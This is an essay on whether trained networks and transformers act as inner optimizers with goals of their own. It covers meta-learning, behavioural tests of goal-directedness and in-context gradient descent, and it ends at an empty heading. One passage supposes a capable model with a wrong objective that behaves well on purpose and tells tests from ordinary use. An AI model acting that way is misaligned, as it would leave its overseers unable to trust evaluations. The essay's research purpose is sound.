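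The description "it only responds to its observations" fits all five biological cases, from the water flea to the rat. It is true of everything, so it is useless as a criterion for inner optimizers.

Shah's claim was about evidence, and this objection doesn't refute it. Suppose that before an experiment we think the odds are one to nine that a network searches internally. If networks that search and networks that don't would both adapt to a new bandit, seeing the network adapt doesn't change those odds. Similarly, a rat that presses a lever for food might be pursuing the food or acting from habit, and its presses don't help us tell which until the food is made unattractive.

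### Too many histories for a table

Comparing adaptation to a glance at a ball also makes it sound easier than it is. Ten days of rain or sun have 1,024 possible histories but only 11 possible counts of rainy days. Twenty days have more than a million histories and 21 counts. The gap is larger in the bandit problem, because each pull has four possible results, a win or a loss on either machine. Twenty pulls have about 1.1 trillion possible histories but only 1,771 possible tallies of wins and losses on each machine.

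A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token sequences. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so it can't store a response to each one. A network that responds well to so many histories has to reduce them to something smaller and calculate its response from that.

Calculation isn't always optimization, however. Counting rainy days, for example, doesn't involve ranking outcomes. Even a system that always finds the best option may do so without searching. One could find the x that maximizes bx − x² by trying many values and comparing the results, but halving b always gives the right answer without any comparison.

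The bandit problem is a harder case because the best choice depends on what the player might find out. Suppose the left machine pays 52% of the time, as a very long record shows, and nobody has ever pulled the right machine, whose chance of paying could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. With one pull left, the player should choose left, since 0.52 is more than 0.5. With two pulls left, pulling left twice earns 1.04 on average. If the player pulls right first, it can stay there after a win, when the formula for rain gives 2/3, and go back to the left machine after a loss:

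$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\cdot 0.52\approx 1.09$$

So the player should try the unknown machine. A network that made this comparison before each pull would be searching through actions and scoring them by expected reward, as the 2019 definition requires. But training could instead produce a network that pulls the same levers without making the comparison, by following a rule that adds a bonus to machines with short records.

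The need to be compact can even favour search. A commenter challenged Demski's supposition that the smallest circuit for a task would never search, and would do something closer to memorizing the results of a search. The commenter pointed out that a circuit can reproduce a program's work without being much larger than the number of steps the program takes. A table for inputs of n bits needs 2ⁿ entries, so memorizing takes a smaller circuit only if the search takes more steps than that. For 20 bits, the table has 1,048,576 entries, and a search that needs 20², or 400, steps would fit into a far smaller circuit. If a short formula exists, it would be smaller than both. Compactness therefore rules out a table, but whether it leads to search depends on the task.

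### Comparing a trained network with an ideal agent

Mikulik, who debated with Hubinger about why networks learn to learn, studied what networks compute in cases like these with Delétang and other colleagues in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). The researchers trained ten recurrent networks on each of 14 tasks for which ideal behaviour can be calculated. Ten were prediction tasks, including one where the ideal answer is (k+1)/(n+2), with coin flips in place of weather. The other four were bandit tasks with two machines. Each episode lasted 20 steps.

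An agent is Bayes-optimal if it does as well as possible on average over the tasks it might face, given what it has observed. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like Bayes-optimal agents. In the episodes that Mikulik and colleagues show, they continued to do so for 30 steps, ten more than in training. Networks from different training runs behaved differently early in training, then converged on the ideal behaviour.

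To compare the insides, Mikulik and colleagues treated both agents as state machines. A state machine has an internal state s. When an input x arrives, a function g gives the next state and a function f gives the output. Machine M simulates machine N if there is a translation φ from N's states to M's states such that

$$\phi\big(g_N(x,s)\big)=g_M\big(x,\phi(s)\big),\qquad f_N(x,s)=f_M\big(x,\phi(s)\big)$$

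Translating N's state and then letting M process the input must give the same state as letting N process the input and then translating. The outputs must also agree. A neural network can't be expected to meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers trained a small extra network to act as φ and measured how large the errors were.

The Bayes-optimal agents simulated the trained networks very well, but the networks did not always simulate the Bayes-optimal agents accurately. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks keep more information than they need. For example, a Bayes-optimal agent is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, because both sequences contain two heads and one tail. In that state, it predicts heads with a probability of 0.6. A trained network may have a separate state for each order. Both of those states can be translated into the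 agent's single state, but that state can't be translated back because it doesn't record the order of the flips.

Matching states alone would have been weak evidence, since the states of untrained networks also matched those of the ideal agent quite well on the bandit tasks. This is probably because a random recurrent network tends to send every history to a different state, so φ can recover the tallies even though the network doesn't use them. It therefore matters that the trained networks' outputs also matched the ideal agent's.

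These results support Shah's side of the argument more than they undermine it. The trained networks do much more than react to their latest input, but they do what the theory of partial observability prescribes, which on the prediction tasks is little more than keeping counts. On the bandit tasks, the ideal agent used Gittins indices, scores that Mikulik and colleagues had calculated beforehand, so it did not look ahead while playing, and a network could match it without any search. All 14 tasks are simple, and Mikulik and colleagues warn that in more complex ones the network may be unable to implement the ideal policy, or training may not produce it.

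A network like this can fail in new conditions without having a goal of its own. Suppose a network that predicts rain by the formula is moved to a region where half the places have a 99% chance of rain each day and the other half have a 1% chance. After one rainy day, the right prediction is 0.98, but the network still predicts 0.67, because its assumption about how common each chance is came from training and is now wrong. This is a mistaken belief and doesn't suggest that the network has a different objective.

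Preferences are harder to account for on this view. A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes only its average return, so if it has a single pull, it is indifferent between a slot machine known to pay half the time and an untried one whose average chance of paying is also a half. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changes the training procedure so that agents with memory become sensitive to risk or to ambiguity. Agents sensitive to ambiguity act differently when they recognize that they lack knowledge, and one that dislikes ambiguity would choose the machine with known odds. This preference comes from training, but the agent applies it to machines it has never encountered. A policy that only responds to its observations can therefore still contain a standard for choosing between options, and it is reasonable to ask whether that standard matches the base objective even if the agent never searches.

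### Evolved networks that learn with fixed connections

Researchers in artificial life had studied the same puzzle years earlier, using simulated evolution to set a network's connections. In *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in an Evolved Situated Agent*, Izquierdo and Harvey (2007) evolved agents that looked for food and had to learn from experience which of two temperatures to associate with it. An agent's connections never changed during its life, but it could learn the association and later relearn it.

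In 2008, Izquierdo, Harvey and Beer, in *Associative learning on a continuum in evolved dynamical networks*, examined how such networks do this. When the temperatures came from a fixed set, the best networks worked much like a finite state machine, which has a limited list of states and rules for moving between them. With two temperatures, one state could stand for "food is where it's warm" and another for "food is where it's cold", and finding food at the temperature that didn't match the current state would switch the network to the other. Both responses would already have evolved, and experience would only select one of them, which is task location on a very small scale.

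When the temperature could take any value in a range, the researchers could no longer extract such a list. They instead found a continuous state machine, whose state can vary smoothly. No list of prepared responses covers every possible temperature, so the network must store something that depends on the temperature it has encountered. The network is still a fixed function of its history, but "selecting a prepared response" no longer describes it well.

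A network can also retain what it picks up in this way. Klos, Kalle Kossio and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical learning of dynamics*, trained networks in advance and then fixed their weights. The networks then learned to produce new patterns of activity by imitating a teacher, and continued producing them after the teacher's feedback stopped. This weakens the objection that changes in activations are too short-lived to count as learning.

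Fixed connections seem to be a disadvantage on some tasks. *Levels of Dynamics and Adaptive Behavior in Evolutionary Neural Controllers* compares recurrent networks with fixed connections to networks whose connections change during life. The two performed similarly on a task resembling reinforcement learning and on one that required adapting to unpredictable changes. The networks with changing connections did significantly better only when, after evolution had finished, the agents had to readjust the link between what they sensed and how they moved.

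## The view that behaviour under disturbance decides

On the disturbance view, an agent is pursuing an outcome if it still brings that outcome about after being pushed off course, for example by a change in the link between what it senses and how it moves. The mechanism it uses doesn't matter. An agent that carries on as before and ends up somewhere else probably isn't pursuing the original outcome. The view's main attraction is that researchers can test this without finding a search or a learning rule inside the network.

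### Reaching the same end

Philosophers such as Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel used this idea in the mid-twentieth century to try to explain how a purely physical system could have a goal. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes the two signs that Nagel looked for. Behaviour is "plastic" if it can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points, and "persistent" if it adjusts, within limits, when something threatens to prevent the goal.

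Nagel's sense of "plastic" is almost the reverse of the biologist's. Biologists call a genotype plastic if it produces different traits in different environments, whereas Nagel calls a system plastic if it reaches the same end in different circumstances. A mammal's blood, for example, stays about 90% water because the kidneys remove more water after the animal drinks and the muscles release more after it sweats. A biologist would call the work of the kidneys plastic because it varies, while Nagel would call the whole system plastic because it keeps the concentration of water steady.

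The biologist Daniel McShea later adopted both of Nagel's signs and argued that some larger field outside the system guides nearly everything that is goal-directed. A homing torpedo can start from many places and correct its course, but only because sound from the target ship reaches it. A sea turtle uses the Earth's magnetic field to return to the beach where it hatched, and McShea argues that its brain could not find the way without that field. If he is right, a search for goals inside a network may find only part of the explanation, because the same weights can lead to different ends under different prompts.

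The best-known difficulty is a marble in a bowl. It rolls to the bottom from any starting point and returns there after a push, so it shows both signs, yet nobody thinks it has a goal. Nagel admitted that without some further condition, "well nigh all processes" would count as goal-directed. He proposed that a goal-directed system must depend on variables that can change independently of each other. Bedau answered with a series of pendulums, including two that meet this condition but have no goal. One hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature, so it depends on two independent variables. The other has a steel bob with a magnet below it, so two independent forces pull it back to rest.

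Nagel's last version required that the system's own structure, and not just the laws of nature, keep the disturbing and restoring forces in balance. A steam engine's governor meets this condition because it controls the engine's speed only while it is connected to the engine. But a marble in a bowl meets it too, because the marble stops returning to the bottom if the bowl breaks. Bedau concludes that no purely descriptive condition will work, and that having a goal involves some kind of value.

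### Optimizing systems

Another response is to count the marble as an optimizer and treat its difference from other optimizers as one of degree, as Alex Flint does in *The ground of optimization* (2020). Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a large set of possible states, the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way.

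One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It starts from a guess x and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the slope of (x² − 2)². If someone changes the current guess from 1.4 to 5 while the program is running, the next steps bring it back down to about 1.41. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. The program doesn't recover from every change, however. With Flint's step size of 0.001, any positive guess below about 15.9 leads to 1.41, but a guess of −3 leads to −1.41.

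A table of moving billiard balls is not an optimizing system, because a nudge to one ball changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap is not one either, because water outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. A marble in a valley is a weak optimizing system. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the marble to the bottom, the system can also handle a barrier across the slope, because the robot can lift the marble over it.

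Flint also considers retargetability, which is whether a very small change could give the system a different target. Altering a few memory cells might make the robot push the marble uphill, and it would overcome obstacles just as well. No such change would make a marble without the robot roll to a new place. A tree is somewhere in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the DNA in all its cells. Retargetability is close to the looser reading of an "explicitly represented" objective, on which some part of the system determines how options score.

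But Flint would probably object to asking whether a network is an optimizer, and would ask about the network together with its surroundings instead. In Filan's example, a person's liver is necessary for earning money. Flint thinks asking whether the liver is "the optimizer" makes no more sense than asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting, because only the whole system, a person together with an economy, moves towards a high bank balance.

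A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* thought it left out the most important part of agency, learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer argued that if we worry about optimizing systems in general, we have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need quite different remedies from AI. On this account, in-context adaptation matters because it lets a network with fixed weights cope with a world it has to identify as it goes.

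### Agents that would change their policy

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a stricter test. They count a system as an agent if a change in the effects of its actions would lead it to change its policy. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails this test, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the direction it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The chance of getting the cheese by choosing right is

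$$0.75\times 0.9+0.25\times 0.1=0.70$$

and by choosing left it is 0.30. Suppose an experimenter now puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change goes left. It would also go left if the cheese stayed where it was but the ice made it slip 75% of the time.

The mouse therefore responds to changes in the ice and in the cheese. To find out which it cares about for its own sake, Kenton and colleagues imagine that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. The mouse would then stop responding to changes in the ice, because its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. They prove that a series of such experiments correctly identifies the decisions and goals, provided that every agent responds in the best possible way to what it knows and several other conditions hold.

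On this view, whether a system counts as an agent depends on which processes we allow to change its behaviour. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that in reinforcement learning the training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because it no longer adapts after training.

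The same reasoning applies to water fleas. Suppose a new predator releases the usual chemicals but catches fleas with helmets more easily. Each flea will still grow a helmet when it senses the chemicals. Over many generations, natural selection should favour fleas that don't, much as it removed the early response to maltose from *E. coli* growing in constant lactose. The lineage together with natural selection counts as an agent because it would change its policy, but the individual flea does not.

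A network that adapts in context is harder to classify. Suppose a bandit network with frozen weights is choosing between two slot machines, and the machines swap payouts halfway through. A well-trained network will move to the other machine. Its policy has changed if "policy" means the way it chooses during this stretch of play, but not if it means the whole function from histories to choices. This is a version of the biologists' problem of deciding how long one event lasts.

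MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) make a related criticism in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", such as the rule that determines where the cheese goes. The same situation can be drawn with or without these labels, but the procedure finds an agent only when they are present. Kenton and colleagues themselves accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the model includes.

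### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing a goal to something if doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the improvement in prediction over a random guess:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{U}(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{*}\in\Pi_{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{*}(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

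Here π is the system's actual policy and U is the goal being tested, written as a utility function that scores outcomes. D is a decision, |D| is the number of options, and Pa_D is what the system can observe when it decides. Π_U contains, for each possible level of success at U, the most random policy that achieves that level. The formula uses whichever of these policies best predicts the actual behaviour, so it allows for systems that pursue a goal without being good at it.

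Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The best predictor in this case also says that the mouse will approach the cheese with a probability of 0.8. With natural logarithms, the score is

$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2-\ln 0.5\approx -0.50+0.69=0.19$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. The formula adds up scores over decisions, so a longer record can provide more evidence. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that goes to it 80% of the time, because the cheese's location predicts their behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark cases of avoidance.

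They tried the measure on a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent had to reach a goal while wind sometimes blew it towards a cliff. When they widened the goal from one square to four, the agent's score for pursuing its actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, even though they used the best possible policy each time. Reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit, because more policies achieve it. When they had an algorithm search for the utility function that made the agent look most goal-directed, the score stayed between about 32 and 35 however wide the goal was.

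### Ability and effort in language models

A low score on a task can mean that a system lacks the ability or that it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities should allow:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R-R_{0}}{R_{c}-R_{0}}$$

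R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R_c is the best average result a system with the model's abilities could achieve. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities.

In one task, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure it as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10% per measurement. With five blocks to choose from, a random pair is 15 cm high on average and the tallest pair 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough, when measuring is its only task, to reach 17 cm, but builds towers of 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm over a random pair, out of the 2 cm its measuring ability allows, so its score is 0.75. Because the score already accounts for measuring ability, poor measuring does not explain the missing quarter.

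Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so. More measurements would have helped, because a single measurement of a 9 cm block has a typical error of 0.9 cm, while the average of nine has a typical error of 0.3 cm.

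Some of the tasks included disturbances. In one, the model had to arrange blocks into two towers of nearly equal height while random actions replaced 20% of its own and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. No model did this perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high for goal-directedness, because they built about as well as they did when building was their only task. In another task, a tower fell partway through, and the models that scored higher on other tasks were generally more likely to rebuild it.

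The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly general about each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed. However, all the tests concerned a goal stated in the prompt. A model might take too few measurements because training had also favoured short answers, so a low score for the stated goal could come from steady pursuit of a different goal.

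### Devaluing the food

Animal psychologists developed a sharper test to find out why a rat presses a lever. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* distinguishes two kinds of voluntary behaviour. An animal performs a goal-directed action with the goal in memory, because the action brings it closer to a reward. It performs a habit more automatically, without the goal in memory, even if the habit usually leads to that goal.

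Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic experiments in 1981. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then devalues the food away from the lever, for example by letting the rat eat until it is full or by making it ill after a meal. Finally, the rat can press the lever again, but this no longer produces food.

The test withholds the food so that the rat can't learn anything new from the devalued food. Suppose three rewarded presses have raised the stored value of pressing to 0.875 under the Rescorla–Wagner rule. A habitual rat still has that value after the food has lost its appeal, because it hasn't pressed the lever since. A goal-directed rat works out the value of pressing from knowing that pressing produces food and that the food is now worth nothing to it, so it presses less from the start. If the lever still delivered the food, the habitual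 rat could also learn to press less, and the two would be harder to tell apart.

Lever pressing fades without reward anyway, so experimenters need a comparison. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, researchers gave mice 45 minutes of free access to either the food flavour they had been earning or a different one, then counted their unrewarded lever presses. They found that mice with limited training pressed significantly less after filling up on the flavour they had earned. General fullness can't explain this, because the mice ate similar amounts in both conditions.

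A related test, contingency degradation, changes the effect of pressing but not the value of the food. Suppose a rat gets a pellet in half of the minutes when it presses and in none of the minutes when it doesn't. The experimenter then also delivers pellets in half of the minutes without a press, so pressing no longer makes food more likely. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes how animals that have learned what their action produces then press less. A system that strengthens whatever comes before food would keep pressing, because food still follows many presses.

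Contingency degradation is a laboratory version of the test in *Discovering Agents*, because it changes how an action influences the world. Devaluation is more demanding, because the rat has to respond to the loss of value before it has pressed the lever and found out what happens, and only a goal-directed rat does this. Kenton and colleagues let their mouse learn about a change through repeated trials, but a habitual rat would also eventually stop pressing if food never came again.

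The same rat can pass the devaluation test at one time and fail it at another. *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing* cites Adams and Dickinson, among others, for the link between long training and habit. Moderately trained rats adapt easily to devaluation, while overtrained rats carry on as before. But failing the test doesn't always indicate a habit. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats ignored devaluation after 2 and 8 training sessions, responded to it after 16, and ignored it again after 31. After 31 sessions they clearly preferred the lever they had trained on to an unfamiliar one, but the rats with little training did not. Those rats had apparently not yet learned which action produced the food, so they had no settled habit.

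### The five cases under these tests

Flint's definition barely distinguishes the five biological cases, because all kinds of living things recover from many disturbances. The other tests distinguish them more clearly.

| Case | Would the response change if it had a different effect? | Would it change at once if its result lost its value? |
|---|---|---|
| A water flea grows a helmet | No, though its lineage's would | No |
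| *E. coli* switches on maltose genes | No, though its lineage's did | No |
| A stickleback habituates to a new place | Unclear | Probably not |
| The immune system selects antibodies | Yes, if binding changes | No |
| A rat presses a lever from habit | Yes, after enough new experience | No |
| A rat presses a lever to get food | Yes | Yes |

The stickleback case is unclear because the fish may explore to find things or only because the place is new. An experimenter could test this by putting new objects in front of it at the same rate whether or not it explored. If it still explored as much as before, exploration would be a response to novelty, not a means of finding it.

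The tests also help identify the goal of antibody selection in the immune system. Selection still produces antibodies that bind tightly if a foreign molecule changes shape, and it can do so even when the target is the body's own tissue. Its goal is therefore tight binding, which usually but not always serves the animal's health.

A network that answers 20 after being given three worked sums has not undergone either test, because nothing in the prompt depends on the answer's effects. To test a language model this way, researchers have to change what it predicts its actions will lead to, or how much it should value the result.

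### One behaviour, many objectives

The oldest objection to any behavioural test is that the same behaviour fits many objectives. Even a bottle cap satisfies the trivial objective of doing whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the system's own actions out of the goal. A mouse's goal can be about the cheese but not the movement of its legs. They point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little, because writing that text is the model's own action. Another solution is to penalize complicated objectives, because an observer would have to tailor them to the behaviour.

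Neither solution rules out the more ordinary rival goals. In the grid experiment, the agent scored higher for pursuing only the nearest goal squares than for pursuing the whole goal that its reward specified. The narrower goal better predicted where the agent went, but that doesn't show that it would have stayed away from the other squares if something had blocked its way to the nearest ones. Likewise, an agent that has encountered only red doors may be pursuing doors or red things, and could score equally high for both.

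A disturbance can separate such rival explanations if they predict different responses to it. A blue door can show whether an agent seeks doors or red things, and devaluing the food can show whether an animal presses a lever for the food or out of habit. MacDermott and colleagues suggest extending their measure to test goals under changed conditions, where a true goal should still predict behaviour, while a spurious one predicts it only in the conditions where it was found. They leave that extension to later work. Their present measure can give two almost identical policies very different scores if one early choice takes them to different parts of the environment.

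This reply is strong against any particular rival, but researchers have to think of the rival before they can test for it. It is weaker against a system that behaves well because doing so serves its own objective. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success becomes a poorer sign of alignment as systems become more capable, because a system with the wrong objective may find good behaviour useful. If such a system can tell a test from ordinary use, its response to a disturbance in the test may not reveal what it would do elsewhere.

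MacDermott and colleagues accept that looking inside a network could help with both problems, though in 2024 they considered behavioural methods more practical. They hope to combine the two approaches by searching for goals that concern a network's internal activations as well as the outside world.

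## Whether transformers run an optimization algorithm when they adapt to a prompt

Researchers have looked inside transformers to see how they adapt to a prompt, which is easiest when the network is small and the algorithm it might be running can be written down in advance. In the simplest cases, they found gradient descent, the method used in training, running in the activations. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that such transformers become mesa-optimizers. If they are right, training may produce inner optimizers wherever it rewards good use of a prompt. That depends on how far the result extends beyond simple cases, and on whether an algorithm that can only reduce one kind of error has an objective in any interesting sense.

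### One gradient step written as attention

Suppose a prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), where the first number in each pair is an input x and the second an output y, and then asks for the output when x is 3. A very simple model of such data is y = wx, with one adjustable number w. Half its squared error on the examples, and the result of one step of gradient descent on that quantity, are

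$$L(w)=\tfrac12\sum_i (w x_i-y_i)^2,\qquad w_1=w_0+\eta\sum_i (y_i-w_0x_i)\,x_i$$

where η is the step size. If w starts at 0 and η is 0.2, the new w is 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2), which is 2. The prediction for 3 is therefore 6.

Attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens, can give the same answer through a calculation that looks quite different. Each token supplies a key and a value, and the token whose output is unknown supplies a query. The layer multiplies the query by each key to get a score, then adds up the values, each multiplied by its score. If the inputs are the keys, the outputs are the values and 3 is the query, the scores are 3 and 6, and the sum is 2×3 + 4×6 = 30. The layer's weights can also multiply the result by 0.2, which gives 6 again.

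The two methods agree because they compute the same sum in a different order:

$$\Big(\eta\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)x_q=\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x_q)$$

Here x_q is the query. Gradient descent, on the left, combines the examples into a value of w and then applies it to the query. Attention, on the right, compares the query with each example and then adds up the results. The layer predicts exactly what a model with w = 2 would predict, but the number 2 never appears in its activations.

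The equality also holds when each input is a list of numbers, but it requires linear attention, which uses the scores unchanged. Ordinary transformers apply softmax, which makes the scores positive and makes them add up to 1. Softmax turns scores of 3 and 6 into shares of about 0.05 and 0.95, so the layer would return about 3.9. A weighted average of 2 and 4 can't reach 6 unless something rescales it afterwards.

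Several layers can take several steps of gradient descent if each layer changes the data instead of w. With a step size of 0.1, the first step gives w = 1, which predicts 1 for the first output and 2 for the second. The first layer subtracts these predictions from the actual outputs, 2 and 4, leaving 1 and 2. It also changes the query's output from 0 to −3. The next layer applies the same rule to the new numbers, leaving 0.5 and 1 for the examples and −4.5 for the query. Reversing the sign of the query's output gives 3 after one layer and 4.5 after two, the same predictions as one and two steps of gradient descent on w.

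### Small transformers trained on regression

A layer of linear attention can take a gradient step, but training may not produce a layer that does. To test this, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer on prompts with ten examples, each with ten input numbers and one output. Every prompt followed a new random linear rule, so the layer could not succeed by memorizing rules. Training reduced its squared error on an eleventh input, whose output the prompt omitted.

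The researchers compared the trained layer with one step of gradient descent, using the step size that worked best across 10,000 tasks. On new tasks, the two made almost identical predictions, and a small change to any input number changed both predictions by almost the same amount. Different algorithms can agree this closely, so the researchers also compared the weights. After they corrected for an arbitrary scale factor, the trained weights were so close to the handwritten ones that averaging the two sets did not change the error.

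The trained layer also failed under the same conditions as gradient descent. A fixed step size suits inputs of a certain size. In the example above, 0.2 is exactly right, but if the examples were (2, 4) and (4, 8), which follow the same rule, the same step would give w = 8 and a prediction of 24. When the researchers used larger inputs than in training, the layer's error grew just as gradient descent's did. They also reduced the layer's step by a quarter and applied it 50 times in a row, and its error fell along the same curve as gradient descent's. The evidence that this one layer carries out a gradient step is about as strong as such evidence can be.

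With more layers, the transformers outperformed the same number of steps of plain gradient descent. The researchers could describe them with a variant they named GD++, which also rescales the inputs between steps. Gradient descent is slow when inputs vary much more in one direction than in another, because a step small enough for the first direction is too small for the second. GD++ changes a spread of λ into λ(1 − γλ)², where γ is an extra adjustable number. If γ is 0.05, spreads of 9 and 1 become about 2.7 and 0.9, so a single step size suits both much better. GD++ matched the predictions and weights of a transformer that used the same layer twice. For a transformer with five separate layers, the researchers had to fit ten additional numbers, and averaging the weights no longer preserved performance.

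Softmax also weakened the match. For small scores, it acts roughly as if it added 1 to each score, which introduces an error that a single layer could not remove. A layer with two attention heads, which are parallel copies of the operation, came much closer by subtracting one head's output from the other's, which cancelled the extra 1s. LayerNorm, a standard component that rescales activations, made the match worse too.

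Another simplification was that each example's input and output shared one token. When the researchers put them in separate tokens, a two-layer transformer learned to copy each output next to its input in the first layer. It then matched one gradient step rather than two, because only the second layer was left to learn from the examples. The copying layer needed softmax, which interferes with the gradient step but also seems to help prepare the data for it.

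The same idea extends to curves. The researchers added a small network before the attention layer to process each token separately, and gave the transformer ten points from a sine wave of unknown height and phase. The small network turned each point into a set of features, and the attention layer did something close to a gradient step on a linear model of those features. The transformers that Ku and colleagues trained on waves may have worked the same way. Training would have prepared the features, and the examples in the prompt would have determined how to combine them.

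### From worked examples to next-token prediction

Perhaps unsurprisingly, transformers trained only on regression prompts learn regression. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) therefore trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. Each item was a list of numbers. In the simplest version, the next item was the current one multiplied by a hidden matrix, plus a little noise, and every sequence had a new matrix. A transformer could predict well only by working out the matrix from the sequence so far.

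The researchers proposed that the transformer does this by reducing

$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\,\lVert s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2$$

where the s's are the items and Φ is an implicit estimate of the hidden matrix. The formula measures how badly Φ would have predicted each past item from the one before it. They call it the "mesa-objective".

A single layer of linear attention again learned one gradient step almost exactly, as long as each token already contained two neighbouring items. In a transformer with six such layers, the researchers could replace the 3,200 weights of each attention head with 16 numbers and lose almost no accuracy. However, they could not connect the resulting formula exactly to their theory.

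For complete transformers, with softmax and the other standard components, the evidence was less direct. Probes predicted the next item from the activations more accurately at each deeper layer. Transformers with three and seven layers improved over the course of a sequence almost exactly as three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm did. The researchers also replaced softmax layers one at a time with linear layers trained to imitate them. When the items were long enough lists, replacing any layer after the first made little difference. The first layer, which copies neighbouring items together, could not be replaced.

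These results are consistent with gradient descent, but any method that refines its answer from layer to layer would probably produce better guesses in deeper layers. A mistake the same transformers made on ordinary regression prompts, which alternate inputs and outputs, is more informative. Their error briefly rose before it fell. The researchers traced the rise to the copying layer, which pairs every item with the next one, even when that means pairing an output with the input of an unrelated example. For the two examples and query used above, the sequence is 1, 2, 2, 4, 3. An algorithm that treats every neighbouring pair as an example would fit 1→2, 2→2, 2→4 and 4→3. The best-fitting slope is 26/25, or 1.04, so it would answer about 3.1 instead of 6.

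A standard least-squares calculation on all neighbouring pairs showed the same brief rise in error. When the researchers trained a special token to separate the examples, the transformers did considerably better. The early error is easy to explain if training had taught the transformer a general procedure for fitting each item to the previous one, which it then applied to a different kind of data.

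### When training finds the gradient step

The experiments show that training can arrive at gradient descent, and *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves that it must under certain conditions. The paper analyses one layer of linear attention trained on sequences of lists of numbers. At every step, each number in the list is multiplied by its own hidden factor of size 1, so its size never changes. The analysis assumes that the layer's weights start in a convenient diagonal pattern. If the numbers at the start of each sequence are drawn independently from the same distribution with a mean of zero, training leads the layer to take exactly one gradient descent step on squared error, starting from an estimate of zero.

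This inner algorithm can still predict poorly. If the starting numbers follow a normal distribution, the layer's prediction is on average only a fifth of the true value, however long the prompt, because training produces one step size for numbers of every size. With long training sequences, that step size is the average fourth power of the starting numbers divided by their average sixth power, which is 3/15, or 0.2, for a normal distribution with a variance of 1. In a long prompt, the prediction is the true value multiplied by this step size and by the square of the starting number. The prediction is therefore 0.2 times the true value when the starting number is 1, and 1.8 times the true value when it is 3. The average square is 1, so the average ratio is 0.2.

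Zheng and colleagues found special cases in which one step is enough, such as lists whose only non-zero number has a fixed size. They also proved that if every sequence starts with a list of ones, training does not produce plain gradient descent. Their simulations suggest that it instead produces a variant that rescales the inputs. Whether a trained layer contains plain gradient descent can therefore depend on how the training sequences begin.

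### Whether language models do the same

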